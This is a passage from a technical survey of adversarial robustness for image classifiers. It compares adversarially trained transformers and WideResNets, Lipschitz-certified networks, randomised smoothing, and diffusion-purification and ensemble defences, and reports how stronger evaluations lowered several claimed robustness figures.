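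The two groups also differ on activation functions. At ReLU's kink, a tiny change in the input can abruptly shift the gradients that both the attack and the training rely on. SiLU, which multiplies its input x by 1/(1 + e^(−x)), has a similar shape without the kink. On ImageNet, replacing ReLU with SiLU raised a ResNet-50's PGD accuracy by 3.48 points, and GELU, another smooth function, raised it by 2.53. Versions of SiLU with extra learned parameters did slightly worse than plain SiLU.

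Huang and colleagues found that the benefit of smooth activations depends on how the network is trained, especially on weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every update. Smooth activations worked properly only when weight decay was not applied to the learned scale and shift in batch normalisation, a step that rescales each channel. Peng and colleagues reply that excluding these two parameters is simply the correct way to use weight decay. A researcher who applied weight decay to every parameter could easily conclude that smooth activations do not help.

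Even with the right exclusion and a separately tuned weight decay for each function, ReLU did better in most of Huang and colleagues' 100-epoch runs. SiLU did better on CIFAR-10 when they trained for 400 epochs with weight averaging. Peng and colleagues tested the activation on its own only on ImageNet, and their CIFAR comparisons change every part of the network at once. So both studies support SiLU for the long training runs behind the strongest CIFAR-10 networks, but ReLU may be just as good for short runs on small images.

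### Vision transformers on small images

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes each patch using information from all the others, whereas a convolution combines only neighbouring values. Transformers had done well on ImageNet but poorly in adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The best such transformer listed by Peng and colleagues had 104 million weights and reached 57.58% accuracy under AutoAttack.

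Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), suspected that transformers were overfitting for lack of data. (They are not the Wu and colleagues who optimised training images.) They took Wang and colleagues' 50 million generated images and most of their training recipe, and replaced the WideResNet with a standard transformer. ViT-B/2 and ViT-L/2 are a base and a large version, and the 2 means that each patch is 2 by 2 pixels. These are the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255:

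| Network | Weights | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WRN-70-16, modified by Peng and colleagues | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

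After 2,000 epochs, ViT-B/2 scores 0.6 points higher than the ordinary WRN-70-16, with a third of the weights and little more than half the computation per image. ViT-L/2, which is slightly larger than the WideResNet, scores 1.5 points higher. Training ViT-L/2 five times as long adds another 2.8 points. Wu and colleagues did not train a WRN-70-16 for that long, but Bartoldson and colleagues had trained a larger WideResNet for a similar time on more and better generated images, and it reached 73.71%.

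The lead over WideResNets is smaller on CIFAR-100, where ViT-B/2 reached 42.74% robust accuracy after 2,000 epochs, compared with 42.67% for the WRN-70-16. ViT-L/2 reached 44.07% after 6,000 epochs. Clean accuracy improved much more, from 75.22% for the WRN-70-16 to 82.45% for ViT-L/2.

The transformer depends heavily on generated images. Wu and colleagues trained ViT-B/2 for 1,000 epochs with different shares of them and tested it with forty-step PGD:

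| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

The transformer misclassifies almost a quarter of clean test images when trained without generated images, and once those are included, the real training images add little. Wang and colleagues had found that WideResNets did best when 80% of the training images were generated, and the difference fits the idea that transformers need more data.

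Transformers also needed different training settings. With stochastic gradient descent, the usual optimiser for WideResNets, ViT-B/2 reached only 75.06% clean accuracy, so Wu and colleagues switched to the Lion optimiser. To check that Lion was not responsible for the whole gain, they used it on a WRN-28-10, where it raised robust accuracy only from 67.31% to 67.42%. The best TRADES weight for ViT-B/2 was β = 3 instead of 5. Some earlier failures with transformers may therefore have come from using settings that suited convolutional networks.

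ViT-B/2 keeps its advantage against an unfamiliar attack. In the ℓ2 test where Peng and colleagues' network did badly, ViT-B/2 scored 72.00%, 2.2 points above the ordinary WRN-70-16.

### ImageNet and pretrained weights

On ImageNet, training settings can matter more than the type of network. A small ConvNeXt trained with Peng and colleagues' fast method, which suits ResNets, had 10.51% accuracy under PGD at 4/255. A ConvNeXt of the same size, trained with settings chosen for it, reached 41.60% under AutoAttack, a harder test. Results for the transformer ViT-B/16 also vary. Peng and colleagues list an AutoAttack accuracy of 34.62% from earlier work, while *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* reports 48.06% for the same design, also trained from scratch.

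Carefully trained convolutional networks and transformers of equal size perform similarly. With 104 million weights, Peng and colleagues' modified WRN-101-2 reached 48.94%, while the best transformer of that size in their comparison reached 47.60%. With 26 million weights, the modified ResNet-50 reached 44.14% and a transformer reached 41.78%.

Starting from pretrained weights makes a larger difference than either design. Adversarial training usually starts from random weights, but it can also start from a network that has already learned general image features. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* used DINOv3, a family of networks trained on unlabelled images. Starting from DINOv3 weights raised ViT-B/16's accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.06% to 54.88% and its clean accuracy from 70.69% to 74.67%. ConvNeXt-B reached 54.34% under AutoAttack when it also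 started from DINOv3 weights, so the two designs again performed almost equally well.

Unlike a diffusion model's features, these pretrained features help only as a starting point, not as a guide during training. When the same researchers trained a classifier to imitate DINOv3 features while under attack, training collapsed within a few epochs, even when they gave the imitation very little weight.

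Pretraining is hard to classify as an improvement to the data or to the model. It resembles a change to the model because it changes only the weights that training starts from, but its benefit comes from a large number of extra images.

### MeanSparse and the top of RobustBench

Amini and colleagues' MeanSparse (2024) changes the network after adversarial training. It suppresses small variations of the network's internal features around their average values and lets larger ones through. An attacker limited to small changes in the input often works by shifting many features slightly, and this step removes some of those shifts before they add up.

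With MeanSparse, a WRN-94-16 correctly classifies 93.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 75.28% of those perturbed by AutoAttack at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% under the same attack with the same architecture, so the gain is about 1.6 points, with clean accuracy almost unchanged.

MeanSparse's leaderboard score may be too high, because flattening small variations also flattens the gradient, as rounding does. AutoAttack has already overestimated the robustness of one such defence, k-winners-take-all, so attacks designed specifically for MeanSparse are a more informative test.

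MeanSparse still led RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 ranking when *VanillaBench* surveyed the leaderboard in 2026. None of the 98 models in that ranking was newer than 2024. Wu and colleagues' ViT-L/2 scored 0.31 points lower on the same test, a gap too small to show which network is more robust.

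## Networks with a built-in limit on sensitivity

The designs in the previous section still rely on adversarial training, and the evidence that they are robust is that known attacks fail. A stronger model-centric position is that robustness should follow from the architecture and come with a proof. The main approach is to build a network whose scores cannot change quickly as the input changes, whatever the attack.

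### From a Lipschitz constant to a certificate

The limit applies to the Lipschitz constant L, the measure of smoothness in Bubeck and Sellke's law. If F(x) is the list of scores that a network gives to the classes for an image x, L is the smallest number for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖₂

holds for every pair of images x and x′. If L is 1, moving the image an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 moves the list of scores by at most 0.1.

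The product of the layers' constants is an upper bound on L. If one layer can stretch a change by a factor of up to 2 and the next by up to 3, a change of 0.1 becomes at most 0.2 and then at most 0.6. The bound grows quickly with depth. For example, 50 layers with a constant of 1.1 each give a bound of about 117.

The product can also be far higher than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the bound is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on these networks by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), explains that after ordinary training the bound is usually too high to be useful. Designers therefore control the constant from the start.

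A known constant leads directly to a proof of robustness. If an attacker moves the image a distance r, the list of scores moves by at most Lr. The most efficient way to overturn the prediction is to lower the top score and raise the second by the same amount, Lr/√2 each, which narrows the gap between them by √2·Lr. The prediction cannot change while this is smaller than the gap, so the certified radius is

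r = (top score − second score) / (√2 · L).

With a gap of 0.8 and L = 1, the certified radius is 0.8/1.414, or about 0.57. At that distance, the attacker can at most lower the top score by 0.4 and raise the second by 0.4, which produces a tie. The calculation takes one forward pass, and the guarantee holds against every possible attack within the radius.

A large gap does not guarantee robustness if L is unknown. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a gap of 10.2, but changing the image by about 0.07 closed it. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image.

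### Why certified and AutoAttack figures don't compare

The certified ℓ2 radius of 0.57 does not cover the usual ℓ∞ test. That test allows an attacker to change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, which is a change of ℓ2 length √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, three times the certified radius. The certificate covers ℓ∞ changes only up to about 2.6/255. It does cover changing a single value by 0.57, which is 18 times what the ℓ∞ test allows. Since neither test allows every change the other does, we cannot rank a certified accuracy under ℓ2 against an AutoAttack accuracy under ℓ∞.

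Papers on these networks usually report results at ℓ2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. These radii are small. Raising every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by a single step of 1/255 is an invisible change, but it moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 0.22, so a certificate at 36/255 does not cover it.

### Keeping each layer within the limit

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weights can stretch an input. Spectral normalisation divides the weights by this number, which makes the constant 1.

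That makes the certificates valid but often too small. In the two-layer example above, dividing each layer by 2 gives one layer that keeps the first value and quarters the second, and another that does the reverse. Together they quarter both values, so the true constant is 1/4. The product of the two layers' constants is 1, so the certified radii are four times smaller than they could be.

Orthogonal weights avoid this loss. An orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects its input, so it preserves every length, and a chain of such layers has a constant of exactly 1. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to obtain orthogonal or nearly orthogonal weights:

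- A penalty in the loss pushes the weights towards orthogonality. It is simple, but the weights only come close, so the limit is not strict.
- A formula computes the weights from unrestricted parameters. For any square matrix θ, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal. In two dimensions, this formula turns a free number t into a rotation by the angle t.
- The optimiser itself moves along the set of orthogonal matrices, so that no update leaves it.

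Convolutions are harder to control, and several methods need Fourier transforms in every layer. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) proved that, if the image wraps around at its edges, a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only when it just shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign. Their network, also called LipNeXt, therefore has no convolutions. Each block mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices and shifts a quarter of them by one pixel, some in each of the four directions. Removing the shifts lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 from 73.2% to 53.6%.

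The ReLU activation function never stretches a change, but it shrinks many changes by setting negative values to zero. Most of these networks instead use MinMax, which sorts values in pairs. For example, it turns (−1, 3) into (3, −1), which has the same length. LipNeXt takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

### What the limit costs

The limit on L rules out attention, the central operation in vision transformers. Attention multiplies the input by itself, so its sensitivity grows with the size of the input, much as the slope of x² grows with x. Researchers have built substitutes with a fixed limit on sensitivity, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The design that did best in adversarial training on CIFAR-10 therefore can't be used here.

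In theory, the remaining designs can represent a wide range of functions. Brau and colleagues cite proofs that two kinds of network with a constant of 1 can approximate any function that respects the same limit. One kind uses GroupSort, a general form of MinMax, and the other uses ReLU with residual connections. The proofs cover functions with a single output, while a classifier has one per class.

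These networks have tended to underfit their training data. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, started from LiResNet, then the best such design. Adding blocks beyond about a dozen improved it little, and at that size it still could not fit the CIFAR-10 training images completely. Hu and colleagues suspect that small overestimates in each layer's constant multiply with depth and over-restrict very deep networks.

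Certifying robustness can also require more capacity than achieving it. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) demonstrates this with points in a plane that a simple bent line separates robustly. Two hidden neurons are enough to represent the line, but certifying nearly all the points took about a hundred times as many. The certificates are tight only if the score keeps rising with distance from the boundary at the fastest rate allowed. Around a corner, points at equal distance from the boundary form a curve, and a network made of flat pieces needs many pieces to approximate that curve.

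The training loss must also encourage large gaps between the true class's score and the others, because a network with L = 1 and tiny gaps has valid certificates whose radii are too small to be useful. One common loss subtracts √2·L·ε from the true class's score before computing the cross-entropy, where ε is the target radius. To keep this loss low, the true class's score must exceed the others by more than an attack within that radius could remove. Training doesn't require running any attacks.

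### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

These are certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at the three usual ℓ2 radii. BRONet is a 2025 design with orthogonal convolutions:

| Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | No | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 64 million weights | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
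| LipNeXt, 256 million weights | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LiResNet as improved in 2023 | Yes | 87.0% | 78.1% | 66.6% | 53.5% |
| BRONet | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million weights | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million weights | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Generated images matter here as much as they do in adversarial training. In 2023, Hu and colleagues started with a LiResNet that was already trained partly on generated images and scored 70.0% at 36/255. Adding large fully connected layers with orthogonal weights raised the score to 75.6%. Using a better diffusion model, filtering, and three generated images for every real one raised it to 78.1%. The final network scored 69.2% when they trained it on real images alone, so the generated images added 8.9 points, compared with 5.6 from the changes to the architecture.

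They think generated images help because they are easier on average, so a network short of capacity wastes less of it on outliers. Training accuracy did rise faster on generated images. But generated images also helped networks with too much capacity for their data. As Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt without generated images, clean accuracy kept rising while certified accuracy eventually fell, which they attribute to robust overfitting. With generated images, the largest version was the best at every radius. Extra data seems to be more useful when a network has spare capacity, though it still helps when capacity is short.

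Adding training data brings diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement by Prach and Lampert, who found that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 grew logarithmically, by about five points with each doubling of the training set.

On ImageNet, at a radius of 36/255, the improved LiResNet reached a certified accuracy of 38.3% in 2023, and BRONet later reached 40.7%. Both were trained with generated images. LipNeXt reached 41.2% without them, but it has 2 billion weights, compared with BRONet's 86 million. Its lead over BRONet is clearer in clean accuracy (57.0% compared with 52.3%). At a radius of 1, a separately trained LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet.

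Under AutoAttack at the same three ℓ2 radii, the improved LiResNet scored 82.3%, 76.4% and 69.6%. These scores are upper bounds on its true robust accuracy, while the certificates give lower bounds. The gap between the two grows from about 4 points at 36/255 to 16 at 108/255.

These results come from ℓ2 attacks, so we can compare them with those of adversarially trained networks. The transformer ViT-B/2 from the previous section kept 72.00% accuracy at a larger ℓ2 budget of 0.5, even though it was trained on ℓ∞ attacks. Like many certified defences, networks with a built-in limit on sensitivity give up some robustness to gain a provable guarantee.

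### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any architecture, provided the classifier copes with noise. It makes many copies of an image, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the class the classifier predicts most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the top class has probability p₁ under the noise and the runner-up p₂, the answer cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, cleaned each noisy copy with a diffusion model before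 classifying it, and reached 74% at 0.5 and 64% at 1.0. Both figures are far above LipNeXt's 22.4%, but they come from only 100 images, so the margin of error is about ten points. The method used 10,000 noisy copies per image, and because the predictions are a sample, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

### When the program does not match the proof

A Lipschitz certificate has no such sampling error, but its proof assumes exact arithmetic, and computers round numbers. Brau and colleagues describe faults that other researchers found in the reference code for GloRo, a widely used training method. One model appeared to have certificates for 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance. Errors often come from estimating the spectral norm with a method that approaches it from below. If the method stops early, L is too small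 and the radius too large. Hu and colleagues also found that the public code for SLL, another type of layer, exceeded its own Lipschitz limit.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines a certifier that uses exact arithmetic and has been formally proven correct, but the networks it certifies still round their calculations. For three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about 0.000002 or less, which are far too small to matter.

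The result changed when Murray acted as an adversary who sets the weights. He added a huge constant to the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and subtracted its effect in the next layer. The two cancel in exact arithmetic, but 32-bit arithmetic rounds off small digits that decide the class. The network was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found an image within that radius that the network classified differently. On CIFAR-10, the same change produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued.

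Murray's certifier adds a bound on the rounding error and rejects all the false certificates he had found. It loses little certified accuracy except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment recovers most of the loss. False certificates therefore look like an avoidable engineering problem, though they are a serious concern for anyone who downloads a network from a stranger.

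### What a certificate is worth

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that certification, as researchers now present it, may amount to "security theater". Their central point is that even a sound certificate proves only that a prediction is stable, and a stable prediction can be wrong. For example, a classifier that gives every image the same answer would have a certificate for every image.

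An attacked image can also have a certificate. Suppose a network with L = 1 labels a photograph "cat" with a gap of 0.2, which gives a certified radius of 0.14. An attacker who moves the image by 0.71 or more could reach a point that the network labels "dog" with a gap of 0.8 and a certified radius of 0.57, which is a better certificate than the original's. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates help an attacker who can see them, by showing where not to search.

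They also object to the threat model. Certified radii are often too small to cover all invisible changes, as the figures for 36/255 show, and an attacker can choose a different norm or rotate the image. They fear that the word "guarantee" will lead organisations to neglect other protections. They call for studies of this prediction but offer no measurements of their own.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, had already set out much of the reply. They propose that a system refuse to answer whenever the certified radius is below the attacker's budget. Suppose the budget is 0.5 and the system receives the "dog" image with its radius of 0.57. If the attacker stayed within budget, the original image lies inside that radius, so the network would have classified it as "dog" too. The system therefore doesn't need to detect whether anyone altered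 the image. The cat photograph is no counterexample, because reaching the "dog" point took a change of at least 0.71, which is more than the budget allows.

Cullen and colleagues accept this for attackers who are known to stay within the budget. The remaining disagreement is about whether the budget is relevant outside a benchmark. Mangal and colleagues treat resistance to small ℓp changes as a minimum requirement for safety-critical uses, and note that methods developed for it carry over to other changes, such as rotations. They also stress that certified accuracy holds against future attacks. This is a substantial advantage, even at small radii, because so many empirical defences have failed.

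Their further claim, that accuracy, robustness and certification do not conflict in principle, has had less practical effect so far. If images of different classes are far enough apart, a function exists that is accurate, robust and easy to certify, but training has not produced one for photographs. A system that used the best LipNeXt network and refused every ImageNet image without a certificate at 36/255 would correctly classify only 41.2% of all the images.

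## Model-side defences that leave adversarial training out

Networks with a built-in limit on sensitivity need no adversarial examples in training, but their certificates cover only small changes. Other defences without adversarial training aim for the usual budget of 8/255 but offer no proof. They change the network, or the procedure that turns an image into a prediction, and their evidence is that known attacks fail. Some reported robustness figures close to or above the best from adversarial training, but tests by other researchers later found much lower figures for several of them.

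### Cleaning the image with a diffusion model

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proposed cleaning every image before an ordinary classifier sees it. The method, DiffPure, adds random noise to the image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it. On CIFAR-10 the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, on a scale where colour values run from −1 to 1. The attacker's budget is about 0.06 on that scale, so the noise should drown out the attack. Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise never moves the distributions of attacked and clean images further apart. But too much noise also erases what the image shows.

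With DiffPure's cleaning step, a WRN-28-10 with only ordinary training had 89.02% clean accuracy and kept 70.64% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The best adversarially trained WRN-28-10 in the comparison reached 65.24% under the same attack. Because DiffPure never trains on a particular attack, it also worked better against unfamiliar ones. With a ResNet-50, it kept 70.9% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 1, compared with 19.2% for a network adversarially trained against ℓ∞ attacks. The main drawback is speed, since each prediction requires many passes through the diffusion model.

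### Why such a defence is hard to attack

DiffPure's randomness is one obstacle for an attacker. PGD follows the sign of each gradient entry, and every run of the defence gives a different gradient. If the true value of an entry is a fifth of the standard deviation of the noise around it, a single run gives the right sign about 58% of the time. Averaging the gradient over 20 runs raises this to 81%, and averaging over 100 raises it to 98%.

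This averaging, called expectation over transformation, lets the attacker search for a single change that fools the classifier on most random draws. It therefore tests whether the defence still works when the attacker accounts for its randomness. With too few draws, the average is too noisy to guide the attack, and the defence looks more robust than it is.

The long computation is another obstacle. Computing a gradient through a hundred denoising steps normally requires storing the results of every step, which takes more memory than most graphics cards have. Nie and colleagues therefore used the adjoint method, which needs little memory because it recovers the gradient by solving a second equation. The gradient's accuracy is limited by that of the numerical solver.

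Both obstacles can produce the obfuscated gradients that misled earlier evaluations, which is why RobustBench excludes defences like DiffPure.

### What better gradients found

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with a shortened denoising process. It removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, so the whole gradient fits in memory. They measured DiffPure in four ways on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

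| Attack | Source of the gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate-gradient attack | Treats the cleaning step as if it changed nothing | 81.45% |
| PGD, averaged over randomness | Adjoint method | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack | Shortened process | 63.60% |
| PGD, averaged over randomness | Shortened process | 46.84% |

The defence is the same in every row. Better gradients lowered the result under PGD by 27.5 points, and using PGD instead of AutoAttack lowered it by another 16.8. *ADBM* (2024) later computed the gradient through the full process, recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, and got almost the same result, 45.83%.

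Other purifiers lost more accuracy in Lee and Kim's tests. GDMP fell from 75.59% to 24.06%, and DISCO, which does not use diffusion, fell from 47.18% to zero. DiffPure did much better at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, with 79.45% accuracy under averaged PGD.

The new figures also change the explanation for DiffPure's success. Nie and colleagues had found that denoising without fresh randomness lowered accuracy from 70.64% to 39.86%, and concluded that randomness protects the classifier. *ADBM* tested a similar pair of denoising methods under its stronger attack and found accuracies of 45.83% and 41.21%. Most of the original 31-point gap therefore probably arose because the first attack handled randomness badly.

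The approximate-gradient attack in the first row works well on simple filters, which leave most of the image alone. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that diffusion purifiers alter even clean images substantially, so a gradient that ignores those changes is wrong. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports 69.08% on CIFAR-10 for a purifier with its randomness fixed, but it used this kind of attack, so the figure may be too high. DiffPure's score fell 35 points when Lee and Kim replaced such an attack with a better one.

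Many researchers now test purifiers with averaged PGD. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses 200 steps and 20 draws, and cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of diffusion defences. AutoAttack has a version for randomised models, but *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) notes that this version is sometimes weaker than the standard one.

Even 46% may overstate what purification can withstand. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues found in 2025 that purification fails when the attacker uses correct gradients and enough random draws, even if the defender takes a majority vote over several cleaned copies. They also designed an attack that makes smooth, natural-looking changes, which a denoiser tends to leave in place. In *TARO* (2026), this attack cut the accuracy of a newer version of DiffPure to 0.0%. That figure isn't directly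 comparable with the 46.84%, because the attack isn't limited to the usual ℓ∞ budget.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) took inspiration from the eye, which constantly makes small movements and sees most of a scene blurred. Their classifier receives four versions of each image at once, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, each with random noise, shifts and colour changes.

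They also use the network's intermediate layers. When an attack makes the final layer see a car instead of a dog, most earlier layers still respond as if to a dog. Fort and Lakshminarayanan therefore attach a small classifier to every layer and combine the answers with a rule they call CrossMax:

1. Within each layer, subtract the highest score from all the scores.
2. Within each class, subtract the highest remaining score across the layers.
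3. For each class, take the median of what is left, or the third-highest value.

Suppose three layers give "cat" and "dog" the scores (5, 3), (4, 2) and (1, 20). A plain average picks "dog" because of the third layer alone. After step 1 the scores are (0, −2), (0, −2) and (−19, 0), and step 2 changes nothing. The medians are 0 for "cat" and −2 for "dog", so CrossMax picks "cat". To change that result to "dog", an attacker has to make most of the layers favour "dog".

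An ensemble of three networks, each starting from a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet, had a reported accuracy of 71.88% on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. The best adversarially trained networks at the time scored 73.71% and 42.67%. The ensemble was tested against the randomised version of AutoAttack, and its CIFAR-10 score came from only 128 images, so the margin of error is about eight points.

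Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained single networks with the published code and attacked them. (This is not the group behind TRADES.) They first checked the original test by giving the network a new final layer, built so that every image had an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one only 60% of the time. They then improved the attack in stages, each added to the one before:

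| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Search on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging over randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and draws, and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax from the search. CrossMax's output depends on whichever layer holds the median, so it gives a poor gradient on every random draw. Averaging over randomness would not have produced this drop, because CrossMax is deterministic.

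The first version of this evaluation contained an error that favoured the attacker. It measured each round of changes from the previous round's result, not from the original image, so the changes could grow to 160/255. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes how Fort found the error, which the evaluators acknowledged and corrected. The figures above come from the corrected version.

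Fort also ran his own attack within the budget on a stronger network and measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100, which is higher than 13.8% but less than half the accuracy originally claimed. He adds that some successful attacks also change what people see. When he showed a lecture audience attacked images of a house and the sea, with a short list of possible answers, most people chose "road" for the house and "mountain" for the sea, as the network had. Two images are too few to show how common this is, but if it is common, some of the counted errors are not errors.

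Zhang and colleagues used 100 images in their tests and could not test the largest networks because they were not public. They did not test the 71.88% ensemble or a version that added adversarial training and scored 78.13%. Even so, their results give little reason to believe either figure. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also hypothesised that a network is robust if attacks on it typically produce recognisable pictures, as attacks on theirs did. Zhang and colleagues found that such pictures can appear even when robustness is low.

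### Networks of coupled oscillators

The highest recent claim of this kind comes from *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026). It builds on the network in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (Miyato, Löwe and colleagues, 2024), where each neuron is an arrow of length 1 instead of a number. The input and neighbouring neurons rotate each arrow over several updates, and the neurons tend to synchronise.

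If a neuron's arrow is at (1, 0) and the combined pull on it is (0.5, 0.5), the update drops the part of the pull that lies along the arrow, leaving (0, 0.5). Adding this to the arrow gives (1, 0.5), and rescaling to length 1 gives about (0.89, 0.45), a turn of 27 degrees. A pull of (10, 0.5) would turn the arrow by the same amount. Each neuron also learns its own rotation, which this example leaves out. The hope is that neighbours pull a disturbed neuron back into alignment before the disturbance spreads.

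Miyato and colleagues reported 58.91% on CIFAR-10 under a randomised AutoAttack and called the network "robust by design". Habibi and colleagues added predictive pretraining. For 400 epochs, the network learns without labels to predict its own representation of one altered view of an image from another view. It then trains on the labels for another 400 epochs. They tested the two ingredients separately:

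| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under randomised AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.17% | 0.31% |
| ResNet-50 with predictive pretraining | 82.04% | 0.17% |
| Oscillatory network | 84.99% | 64.98% |
| Oscillatory network with predictive pretraining | 86.81% | 76.63% |

The last figure is an average over five training runs. They estimate that training took about 1/358 of the computation used for Bartoldson and colleagues' best network.

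### Why 76.63% is not a leaderboard score

The top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench has 75.28% robust accuracy, but that was measured with the standard AutoAttack, which runs four attacks on a deterministic network. The randomised version runs only two attacks, both based on gradients, and averages each gradient over 20 draws. It leaves out FAB, Square Attack and the attacks that target one wrong class at a time. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that the two figures are not directly comparable.

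They instead compare their network with other randomised defences, including DiffPure at 71.29%, and cite Lee and Kim to support the test. But Lee and Kim recommend averaged PGD over AutoAttack for diffusion purifiers, and used it to lower DiffPure's score to 46.84%.

Habibi and colleagues did run further attacks at 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| Randomised AutoAttack, 20 draws | 76.63% |
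| PGD with 100 steps, 5 draws | 76.10% |
| PGD examples computed on a separate ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

They point out that Square Attack, which uses no gradients, is less effective than the gradient attacks, as it should be if the gradients are informative. But the last row shows that images made to fool a different network lower accuracy more than attacks on the oscillatory network itself, a classic warning sign that its gradients are uninformative. Their results put robust accuracy at about 70.6% at most, below the top of the leaderboard, and they concede that stronger adaptive attacks may lower it further.

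Such transferred images barely reduce the accuracy of adversarially trained networks. Mądry and colleagues' network lost only 1.3 points of accuracy to an attack computed on an ordinarily trained copy, while the oscillatory network lost 16. The two tests used different source networks, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is large.

The result is also sensitive to settings. Using four-dimensional arrows instead of two-dimensional ones raised clean accuracy to 92.06% but cut robust accuracy to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues suggest that the extra dimensions let a disturbance escape the pull of the neighbours. The attack works on the four-dimensional network, but the two-dimensional one may either resist it or just have gradients that are harder to follow. The paper's longer list of experiments also includes two runs with identical listed settings that scored 75.85% and 30.13%, so either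 the list omits a difference or training is unstable.

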